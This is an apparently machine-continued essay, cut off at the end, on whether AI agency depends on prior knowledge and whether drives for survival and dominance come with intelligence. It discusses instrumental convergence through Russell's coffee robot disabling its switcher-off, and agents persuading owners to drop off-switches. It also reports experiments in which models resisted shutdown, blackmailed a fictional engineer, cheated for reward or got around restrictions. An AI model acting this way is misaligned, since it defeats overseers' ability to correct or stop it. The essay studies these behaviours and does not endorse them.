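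Pezzulo and his co-authors nevertheless expect two limits in systems that learn only from human data. Such systems may be unable to go beyond what people know and have expressed. They may also cope badly with noise and ambiguity, in which case people might have to redesign homes, factories and roads to suit them. The researchers see more promise in systems that learn by acting, ideally among people, but this is expensive. Real motors wear out and respond late, and methods that work in games with a clear score are hard to extend to anything else.

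Developers have since combined the two approaches by letting pretrained models learn from acting on computers, where actions take little effort and feedback is quick. When a coding agent expects a fix to work, runs the program and reads the error message, it is testing a prediction through action. If understanding requires such tests, agents now partly meet the requirement, though much more in programming than in physical work such as carpentry. If understanding were also said to require a living body, no test result could count against that view, but it would no longer predict anything about what language models can do.

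Chai and Railton reach a similar conclusion from natural history. The earliest organisms had to find food and avoid harm before they had anything worth calling intelligence. Those that adjusted when an action turned out worse than expected solved more of their problems and so survived. Better problem-solving then supported more elaborate agency. Chai and Railton add that acting on an expectation is always an experiment, because the outcome can prove the expectation wrong. They cite AlphaZero, the self-taught game program, whose developers found that it played better as they removed human input.

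This account explains why no animal could have developed knowledge before agency. Organisms had to survive at every stage of their evolution, so intelligence and agency had to develop together. An ancestor that could explain foraging but could not forage would have starved. GPT-4 was in roughly that condition in 2023, but it did not have to obtain its own energy, during training or afterward, because OpenAI paid for its electricity. Chai and Railton accept that pretrained models have changed the debate about whether statistical learning can produce reasoning, though they still consider the models' answers to "what if" questions fairly shallow.

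### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called language a "small veneer" on the surface.

Sutton's case against language models starts from the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that predicting text is not a real goal because the prediction does not change what comes next. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say, so the model cannot check what it has learned. A language model can predict what a person would say about dropping a glass, but in his view it cannot predict what the glass will do. It also does not change when something unexpected happens, because conversations do not alter its weights.

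Patel objected that imitation gives a model a good starting point, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics will get some problems right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. Sutton disagreed. He accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case, because a mathematician can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas people have to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them.

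They also disagreed about humans. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills pass between generations. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and nobody could work them all out alone, so a young hunter has to copy older ones. Sutton agreed, but regarded copying as a small addition to trial and error, which humans share with other animals. Infants wave their hands for months before they can copy anyone. He is probably right about infants, but the seal hunt shows that in a particular craft, people too can learn from others before they can act skilfully.

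Sutton's historical evidence is the pattern he called the bitter lesson in a 2019 essay. AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, done well for a while, and then lost to methods that relied on more computation. For example, AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games of Go, was beaten by AlphaZero, which trained without any human games.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton make a more moderate case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn over months or years from measured results, such as a user's exam marks or resting heart rate, instead of from people's opinions of an answer. If a model learns only from an expert who judges cake recipes by reading them, it will never discover a good recipe that looks wrong to the expert, but it could if someone ate the cake and reported that it was good.

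One of Silver and Sutton's main examples supports Patel as much as Sutton. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Nearly all its data came from its own attempts, which supports Sutton, but it started from human knowledge, which supports Patel. Silver and Sutton also admit that earlier game-playing agents never progressed from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

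Later results count against Sutton's strongest claim, that pretraining gives experience nothing to build on. Agents that began as text predictors can now do software tasks that take a person several days, and much of that ability came from applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models. Silver and Sutton also claim that imitation alone will not produce superhuman ability in many important fields. This is harder to refute, because the achievements of models trained on both text and reward are not evidence against it.

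In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton was less dismissive. He said that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and credited language models with about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was that their weights never change in use. He argued that the world is far too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers could train it on artificial data only after human experts had worked out what the data should look like, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for the experts.

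Tests of memory in AI agents give this complaint some support, since agents gained little from feedback on professional assignments. But the best models improved at Earthborne Rangers with practice while their weights stayed fixed, so models can learn on the job without weight changes.

### Why the first agents failed

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks the field has already tried putting agency first. From about 2013, many researchers trained agents on Atari video games, and OpenAI did a lot of similar work. Karpathy's own project there was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, another of Patel's interviews, he calls the work on games a misstep and says his own project was "way too early". An agent that begins by clicking at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.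 He thinks developers had to build the language model first because it supplies the representations an agent needs.

This is the problem of sparse reward. In one simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the agent's weights *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *α* *R* ∇ log *p*(*a*)

where *R* is the reward, *α* is a small constant and *p*(*a*) is the probability the agent gave to the actions it took. The last term, ∇ log *p*(*a*), is the direction of change that would make those actions more likely. If every attempt earns a reward of zero, the weights never change.

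Suppose that booking a ticket takes ten correct actions in a row, that the agent has 50 possible actions at each step, and that the only reward comes at the end. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, its first reward would take about 3 million years on average. Suppose instead that a pretrained model chooses the right action 60% of the time, because it was trained on many descriptions of how people book tickets. It will succeed about once in 165 attempts, so ten thousand attempts would give it about 60 successes to learn from. If training then raised its accuracy at each step to 90%, it would succeed more than a third of the time.

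Many Atari games hide this problem because they award points every few seconds, even to a player pressing buttons at random. DeepMind's early agent beat people at many Atari games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, which does not award points this way.

The early failures could have been due to slow computers rather than the wrong order, although in the ticket example, a thousand times more computing power would let the random agent manage fewer than two extra steps. A more promising approach than adding computing power is to give the agent extra rewards for curiosity, such as for reaching somewhere new, so that it learns something before it succeeds. Researchers have used such rewards in games but have not yet built a general-purpose agent that way.

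Animals also start with abilities they did not learn. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not learn this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random, and evolution has already supplied most of the ability. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model a useful starting point. He says the result is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect replica of people made from their documents. He thinks further training may make these ghosts more like animals, or they may stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

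Patel disputed the comparison with evolution. He argued that human DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so people must inherit mainly a way of learning, not knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both, because a model picks up facts and also general procedures for working things out from its prompt. He suspects that the facts make agents worse, because agents rely on them too much and do badly on anything that is not on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". If he is right, the knowledge that helped language models become agents now limits them in unfamiliar situations.

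Karpathy also expects models to have more uneven abilities than animals. In *The space of minds*, he notes that an animal has to cope with many different tasks and can die if it fails at any of them, while a model can fail to count the letters in a word without such a consequence.

Karpathy has been more reliable about the order than about the timing. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents did not yet work well enough to replace an employee or intern, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Four months later he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). Continual learning, which he also listed as missing in 2025, remains weak. But his account of the order would lead one to expect such a quick change in programming if the models already had most of the representations they needed and mainly lacked practice.

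Knowledge did not come before agency in AI as a whole. Silver and Sutton divide AI's recent history into an era of simulation, in which agents mastered games, an era of human data, and an era of experience that they think is beginning. The game-playing agents came before language models, and they could act but knew almost nothing. Those that excelled at Go were useless for other tasks. Knowledge came first only in the systems that later became general-purpose agents.

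### Goals and plans in the text

The order may be only partly reversed in language models. People wrote most of the training text to achieve something, such as selling a car, winning an argument or teaching someone to bake. A model that predicts their words well has to learn something about their goals.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show how this could happen. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next statement in 10,000 such articles. The training data didn't identify who wrote each article or indicate that there were different kinds of author.

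The network learned to tell them apart anyway. Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity halfway through an article with 98% accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all of the first five statements from the same set, so even a perfect reader would misjudge about 2% of articles. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

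The same thing happens with real text. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One neuron in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it classified film reviews with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding that neuron at a high or low value.

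A favourable opinion is much simpler than a plan, and the encyclopedia's authors had beliefs but no goals. Andreas also gives examples closer to planning, including one in which he gave a version of GPT-3 the opening of a story where Syd eats a colleague's lunch from the office freezer. In the model's continuation, Syd refills the lunchbox from a vending machine to avoid being caught. Andreas does not conclude that the model is an agent. It has no settled beliefs or aims of its own, since it can continue a text by a physicist or by someone who thinks turnips have feelings. But it can imitate an agent when the text requires one, and he considers this a good starting point for building systems that act on purpose.

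This supports what could be called the borrowed-agency argument. Evolution produced people who could pursue goals, those people wrote down much of what they had learned, and language models learned from their writing. On this view, agency did come before knowledge, but the writers had it rather than the model. Sutton makes much the same observation as a criticism when he says that language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world.

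The argument also helps explain what models were bad at. Recipes and repair manuals describe methods that worked and usually leave out the failed attempts. People rarely write down how they keep their balance or judge the weight of a cup. In the newsletter essay *The Inversion Thesis*, gnowgi points out that a model has learned how the word "cup" relates to coffee, handles and kitchens, but has never felt the difference between a full cup and an empty one. A learner trained on such text should be good at describing plans, worse at recovering from mistakes and worst at physical skills. Language models have improved in roughly that order.

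But reading about agency is different from being able to exercise it. Someone can learn a lot from books by swimmers and still sink. Developers still had to get models to act reliably on what they had read, though the ticket example suggests that the reading made this much easier.

### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency*, by the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), argues that language models are not agents, however well they imitate them. Their three conditions for autonomous agency come from theories that tie the mind to a living body. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three. It builds and repairs itself through its own activity. Some outcomes are good or bad for it because it has to stay alive. And it starts and sustains its interaction with its surroundings.

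Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model clearly fails on the first two counts. It did not produce itself, its own activity does not directly affect it, and its norms and goals come from outside. It partly fails on the third, because it responds to prompts. They call it a "library-that-talks". When it drafts a holiday plan, the plan is structured around someone's purpose, but the model has no purpose in going anywhere. They also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistical machines, because that attitude leads people to overlook both the risks and the uses.

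Agents have since come somewhat closer to meeting these conditions. The software loop keeps an agent acting for days or weeks without a new prompt from a person, and an agent that writes notes changes its own later behaviour. The shop agent Claudius misled itself with a false note. But its goal of making a profit came from its instructions, and nothing was good or bad for it in the way sugar is good for a bacterium.

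Barandiaran and Almendros can therefore be right about autonomous agency even if AI agents do a week's work on a program. Their conditions concern where a system's goals come from and what is at stake for it, and neither seems to determine whether the system can carry out a long task. They also point out that in nature, minds arose from the evolution of agency and not from playing chess. This could matter for whether a language model has a mind, but language models have already solved problems that take people considerable intelligence.

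### Which kinds of dependence remain

The results refute the claim that a system has to be able to act before it can acquire broad knowledge. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions after pretraining alone and 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it had acquired almost all of that knowledge before it experienced any consequences of its actions. The later growth in time horizons also refutes the claim that a system that starts with language can never become a capable agent, at least for work on a computer.

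Language models do not show that a system can learn to act without acting. GPT-4's exam knowledge was not enough for it to complete errands on websites, and the leading agents of 2026 were also trained with extensive reinforcement learning. In the running-total exercise, models trained by reward to reason also stayed accurate after a run of mistakes. Reliable action seems to depend on practice with feedback, as Sutton, Chai and Railton would expect, but the practice can come after the knowledge.

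Broad knowledge may also require agents somewhere in its history. Every general-purpose language model has learned from text that people wrote. Nobody has built a system with broad knowledge of the world from data produced without human activity, so the borrowed-agency argument remains untested. For now, the argument restricts engineers little, because the text already exists.

The older view has its best chance of being right in the physical world. Developers now build many robots on models that first learned from text and images. If those robots learn to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen after modest practice, Brooks's order will be unnecessary for bodies too. Pezzulo and his co-authors argue that some knowledge is available only to a learner that acts, and they will be right if the robots keep failing until they have spent years learning from their own movements.

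## Whether drives for survival and dominance come with intelligence

Language models learned about the world without having to survive in it, but they might still develop animal-like drives as they become more capable. The ancestors of every known intelligent animal had hunger, fear and rivals long before they could reason. Apes, crows and elephants all try hard to stay alive, and many animals fight for rank. These examples make it seem likely that a machine as clever as a person would also want to survive and get its way.

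These animals are poor evidence, however, because natural selection shaped all of them, so their drives could come from either intelligence or selection. Very simple animals are evidence for selection, since a nematode worm avoids danger with only about 300 neurons. Language models offer a different kind of evidence because they have a great deal of knowledge and did not evolve as animals did.

### Why people hear an agent in fluent speech

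People find it hard to judge this evidence fairly, because language models talk. Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a conversation was a living body that could go hungry, get hurt or die. Human brains therefore treat fluent, responsive speech as very strong evidence of such a creature. Evolution also favoured people who were too quick to detect agents, because mistaking a rustle in the grass for a predator wasted only a little energy, while missing a real predator could be fatal.

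Other researchers have given similar explanations of why people treat machines as human. Macrine adds that the impression should persist even in people who know that a model has no inner life. This would explain why some users apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions. Puppets and books are only partial exceptions to the old rule, because a puppet has a puppeteer, a book has a writer, and neither the puppet nor the book can keep up a conversation by itself.

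In an experiment with 2,165 participants that Macrine cites, adding a synthetic voice to a language model made people rate it as more humanlike and its information as more accurate. This fits her account, but people may just find a voice more engaging than text. She proposes a better test, in which everyone would use the same model and hear the same explanation that it has no mind, but for some participants it would have a voice and speak in the first person. If she is right, both groups will say the model has no mind, but the group that hears a voice will tell it more personal information and excuse more of its errors.

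This habit is a reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot wants something, but it is not evidence that AI agents have no wants. Macrine limits her account to conversational systems and leaves open whether agents with tools and lasting memory come closer to having goals of their own.

### Zador and LeCun: intelligence without ambition

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal to win fights but do not make it want to fight. Their argument has four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

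| Step in the argument | Effect of the reversed order |
|---|---|
| Natural selection gave animals their drives to survive and dominate | None |
| Intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply the goals | Supports it |
| AI systems did not go through natural selection | None |
| Nothing else will give AI systems such drives | None |
| Therefore, AI systems will not try to dominate people unless people design them to | – |

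Zador and LeCun use examples from animals to argue that intelligence is separate from dominance. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly complained that predictions of robot takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

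The animal examples show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that it can exist without a drive to survive, since orangutans and elephants both try to stay alive. Language models are better evidence on survival. GPT-4 knew far more than any orangutan and showed no obvious concern for its own future in ordinary use, but it could hardly act, so it had few ways to show such a concern. More capable agents are more informative. They got around restrictions in the cases Anthropic published in October 2026, but none of those cases involved an attempt to survive.

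The reversed order therefore supports the claim that knowledge and drives can exist separately. It doesn't support the unstated premise that drives come only from natural selection. The strongest objections to Zador and LeCun are to that premise or to the claim that AI has escaped natural selection.

### Hendrycks: competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks thinks natural selection also acts on AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions, including web browsers. Google Chrome spread because it suited users better than Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology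 as Chrome.

| Step in the argument | Effect of the reversed order |
|---|---|
| AI systems differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others | None |
| Natural selection occurs wherever these three conditions hold | None |
| Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour | Weakens it slightly |
| Therefore, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish | – |

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would have fewer of its own. Hendrycks expects something similar to happen with companies' AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent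 has more options and will tend to make more money, so other companies will copy it. An agent that persuades its owners that an off-switch makes it less reliable will also tend to stay in use.

Hendrycks bases his claim that selection applies to AI on the Price equation, which describes how a trait becomes more or less common. If copies have the same traits as the originals, it reduces to

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*

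where *z* is 1 for an agent that has the trait and 0 for one that does not, *Z* is the share of agents that have it, *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies than the others. Suppose half of all agents bend the rules, and these leave 1.2 copies each while the rest leave one. The share of rule-benders rises to about 55% after one round and 86% after ten. If customers avoid rule-benders, so that they leave only 0.8 copies each, the share falls to about 44% after one round and 10% after ten.

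Selection makes rule-bending more common in one case and less common in the other. Hendrycks therefore needs a separate reason to expect selfishness to prevail, and part of that reason is a comparison with animals. Animals had to find food and avoid danger from the beginning, whereas language models first spread because people found their answers useful, at a time when the models could do almost nothing for themselves. This difference weakens the comparison only slightly, because selection can favour new traits at any stage and today's agents can do much more.

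### Boudry and Friederich: domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but think Hendrycks has chosen the wrong comparison. Dog breeding meets the conditions too. For thousands of years, breeders have favoured gentle dogs and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding, and most dogs are now much gentler than wolves. Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but that selection by people who know what they want can produce the opposite.

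| Step in the argument | Effect of the reversed order |
|---|---|
| Blind selection favours selfishness, but breeders can select against it | None |
| People decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release | Supports it, but less as agents improve |
| People will mostly choose against selfish systems | None |
| Therefore, competition among developers need not make AI selfish | – |

In biology, the usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated by the same test. It had no part in deciding whether OpenAI would build GPT-5, and it was too weak an agent to copy itself to another computer and keep itself running there, which made it easy to control.

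Competition could still lead developers to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They admit that AI is a harder case because nuclear reactors fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many. Engineers also do not fully understand how AI models work, though breeders produced gentle dogs without knowing about DNA.

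The comparison with airlines has another weakness, because everyone can see a plane crash, but a customer who buys an AI agent may see only that it finished the job and not how. If customers prefer agents that finish more jobs, they may unintentionally reward those that get around restrictions, just as breeders may select for traits other than the ones they want. Boudry and Friederich do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want dangerous AI.

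An AI system could also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already need to be selfish to have something to hide, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it does not address the case where a model acquires a drive to survive in some other way and then hides it.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, the systems would "go feral", and competition among them could produce the drives of wild animals. It is unclear how close this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found only two suitable studies of self-copying, covering models released up to mid-2025, whose results conflicted. More recently, Anthropic reported that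 small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens. Copying alone would not produce these drives, since the copies would also have to differ and compete over many generations. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

In a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of domestication. Breeders started with animals that already had a strong instinct to survive, and have never managed to remove it. Developers of language models started with a program that predicts text, so they have no such instinct to remove unless the program learned one from the text.

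### Omohundro and Bostrom: survival as a means

A machine could also protect itself without any instinct to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to take over other machines, which could help it play more or better chess.

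Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. The philosopher Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence would want, but not about how it would pursue it.

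| Step in the argument | Effect of the reversed order |
|---|---|
| An agent pursues a goal that takes time to achieve | Delays it |
| Surviving and having resources help with almost any such goal | None |
| A sufficiently capable agent will recognise this and act on it | None |
| Therefore, such an agent will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless something counteracts this | – |

This argument can be sound even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no survival instinct. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most people fill out a tax return to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He also points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI agent may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It has a stronger reason to make sure some future agent still has its goal, and therefore to resist anyone who tries to change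 that goal.

The argument came up when LeCun shared his article online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off before it fetches the coffee, but the robot has a button that would switch off that person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best strategy is to press the button, although nobody gave it any hatred or fear of death.

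Symbols make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose *q* is the probability that the person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and *r* is the probability that pressing the button will itself stop the delivery. The robot will succeed with probability 1 − *q* if it does nothing and 1 − *r* if it presses the button. If only the coffee counts, pressing is better whenever *r* is smaller than *q*. In Russell's example *r* is zero, so any risk of being switched off makes pressing the better choice.

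Zador replied that *r* would usually be large, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun replied that any sensible designer would add a penalty for harming people. If the penalty is *c*, on a scale where the coffee is worth 1, pressing the button pays only when

*q* − *r* > *c*

With *r* at zero, a penalty of 0.1 is enough if the risk of being switched off is 5%, but not if it is 50%. A designer could choose a much larger penalty, but would also have to define harm correctly in situations that nobody had foreseen. Russell doubted that designers would manage this, and pointed out that Facebook had had to abandon maximising clicks as its platform's goal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell would not.

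The toy example proves that self-protection can be the best strategy for an agent with a harmless goal, but it doesn't show how often this will happen. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher turntrout later wrote that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training will produce a power-seeking agent.

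LeCun also said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is reassuring for short tasks, but longer tasks give an agent more reason to protect itself, even if its goals stay the same. If an agent has a 1% chance of being switched off each day, the risk during a one-hour task is about 0.04%, which is hardly worth preventing. During a 30-day task, it is about 26%.

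The absence of self-protection in early language models is therefore little evidence for or against instrumental convergence. GPT-4 could have explained the coffee robot to a student, but it did not pursue goals well enough for that reasoning to affect its behaviour. The shop agent Claudius had a reason to protect its money, since it could go bankrupt, but it kept handing out discounts.

### Learning to survive from text and reward

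Two ordinary parts of training could give a model something like a drive to survive. The first is imitation. If models pick up goals from the people whose writing they learn from, they could also pick up the wish to live. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), Bengio named imitation as a possible cause of self-preserving behaviour in AI systems. The second is reward for finishing tasks. A model that is switched off halfway gets no reward, so training could favour avoiding interruption if the model ever had the chance.

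In experiments, models from several developers have sometimes resisted being shut down or replaced, in some cases by blackmailing a fictional engineer. The main dispute is whether these models were protecting a goal or acting out a familiar story about AI. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. Many of the 19 studies they reviewed, on this and other dangerous traits, used artificial situations that may not resemble real use.

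The wording of a test also strongly affects its results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a reasoning version of the Qwen model showed self-preservation bias in 33.2% of cases. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt added that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one. An agent protecting a goal might accept a successor that was likely to share it, but a model playing a character could react the same way, since an heir is less threatening to the character than a rival.

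Experiments that change the training text are more informative about imitation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score, which covers more than self-preservation, from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a narrower experiment that trained models on single replies arguing against shutdown, for example because unfinished work would be lost. The models then made such arguments in conversations of up to eight turns.

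In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic compares imitation and reward as explanations for the blackmail in its own tests. It concludes that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that later training had failed to remove it. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training used ordinary chats without tools, so the model had little practice in behaving well as an agent. Anthropic then trained a model on descriptions of its intended values and on stories about admirable AI systems. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although this material had nothing to do with the test. This would be expected if the model had been playing a character, but the new text could also have changed its goals.

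Reward may matter more in other cases, and it can work together with imitation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to earn reward by cheating. The models also became misaligned in ways other than cheating, and standard safety training fixed their behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. This wider misalignment disappeared when extra text broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad character. Apparently, the models had learned to cheat from reward and had learned to associate cheating with bad character from human writing.

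Imitation and reward should produce drives at different times. A model can pick up a drive to survive by imitating text during pretraining, before it can act on that drive. A habit of avoiding interruption, learned from reward, would have to come later, after the model has practised tasks that last long enough to be interrupted.

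## The rise of humans as a forecast for AI

Some researchers infer from human evolution that AI could become powerful very suddenly, whatever its goals. Apes were competent agents for millions of years without changing the world much. Then one branch acquired language and general reasoning, apparently through a modest biological change, and it now controls what happens to the rest. By analogy, a small advance might make AI much more powerful.

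Stuart Russell calls the resulting danger the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks whether people could stay in control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do about logging, mining and hunting, a position people could put them in without hating them.

The gorilla problem does not depend on the order in which humans acquired their abilities, or on how long that took. Gorillas would be just as helpless if humans had surpassed them gradually. A forecast of a sudden jump in AI abilities relies much more on the details of human history.

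### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the training meant to make it safe will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. His main precedent is human evolution, in which people became able to reach the Moon although natural selection never favoured skill at rocket engineering. He argues that the AI system would not have to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

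Soares imagines developers who train an AI system in video games. They teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, and conclude that making AI safe is easy. When the system becomes much more capable, it keeps its skills but starts to avoid being shut down. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same accurate ways of thinking, because false beliefs lead to failure in any task, but nothing similar pushes a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

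His example of goals that failed to carry over also comes from evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an animal's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it, and both habits spread their genes. Humans can now work out what would spread their genes most, but they invented condoms and still eat for pleasure.

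Anthropic's blackmail tests fit this pattern on a small scale, since safety training on chats did not carry over well to work with tools. But further training made blackmail much rarer, so the failure was at least partly repairable. Soares's larger forecast is harder to test, because he does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not specify the thresholds.

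### Learning that died with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development does not share. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned disappears when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes but have to start learning again. Natural selection slightly changes which genes are common. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass some of what they have learned to other people. Their descendants can build on that knowledge, which anthropologists call cumulative culture.

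Pope uses a rough calculation to show how much difference this could make. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per person in each generation, while the genes get only one. If *N* is the number of updates and *f* is the fraction that culture preserves, then

speed of culture relative to genes = *N* × *f*

If culture preserves only one brain update in 10,000, it accumulates updates about 120,000 times as fast as genes do, which Pope rounds to 100,000. He chose these inputs for illustration. The calculation also treats brain updates and genetic updates as equally useful, though he thinks brain updates are probably better. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because culture would outpace genes as long as people preserved more than about one update in 1.2 billion.

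In Pope's account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly, but this had little effect on the world until people could pass on a useful amount of what they learned. Progress then became far faster. He concludes that the jump came from removing one unusual bottleneck and that we can learn nothing from it about intelligence in general.

AI developers do not have this bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whose weights the algorithm adjusts directly, rather than training millions of models for a lifetime each, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. Researchers have tried two-level methods that are a little more like evolution. One used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner learning process as in the outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

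Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If the factor is ten, even perfect reuse of all earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's computing (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on). Reuse would add more if successive models used similar amounts of computing, but ten earlier models would still add only ten times the newest model's total, far below a factor of 100,000.

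### When culture took off

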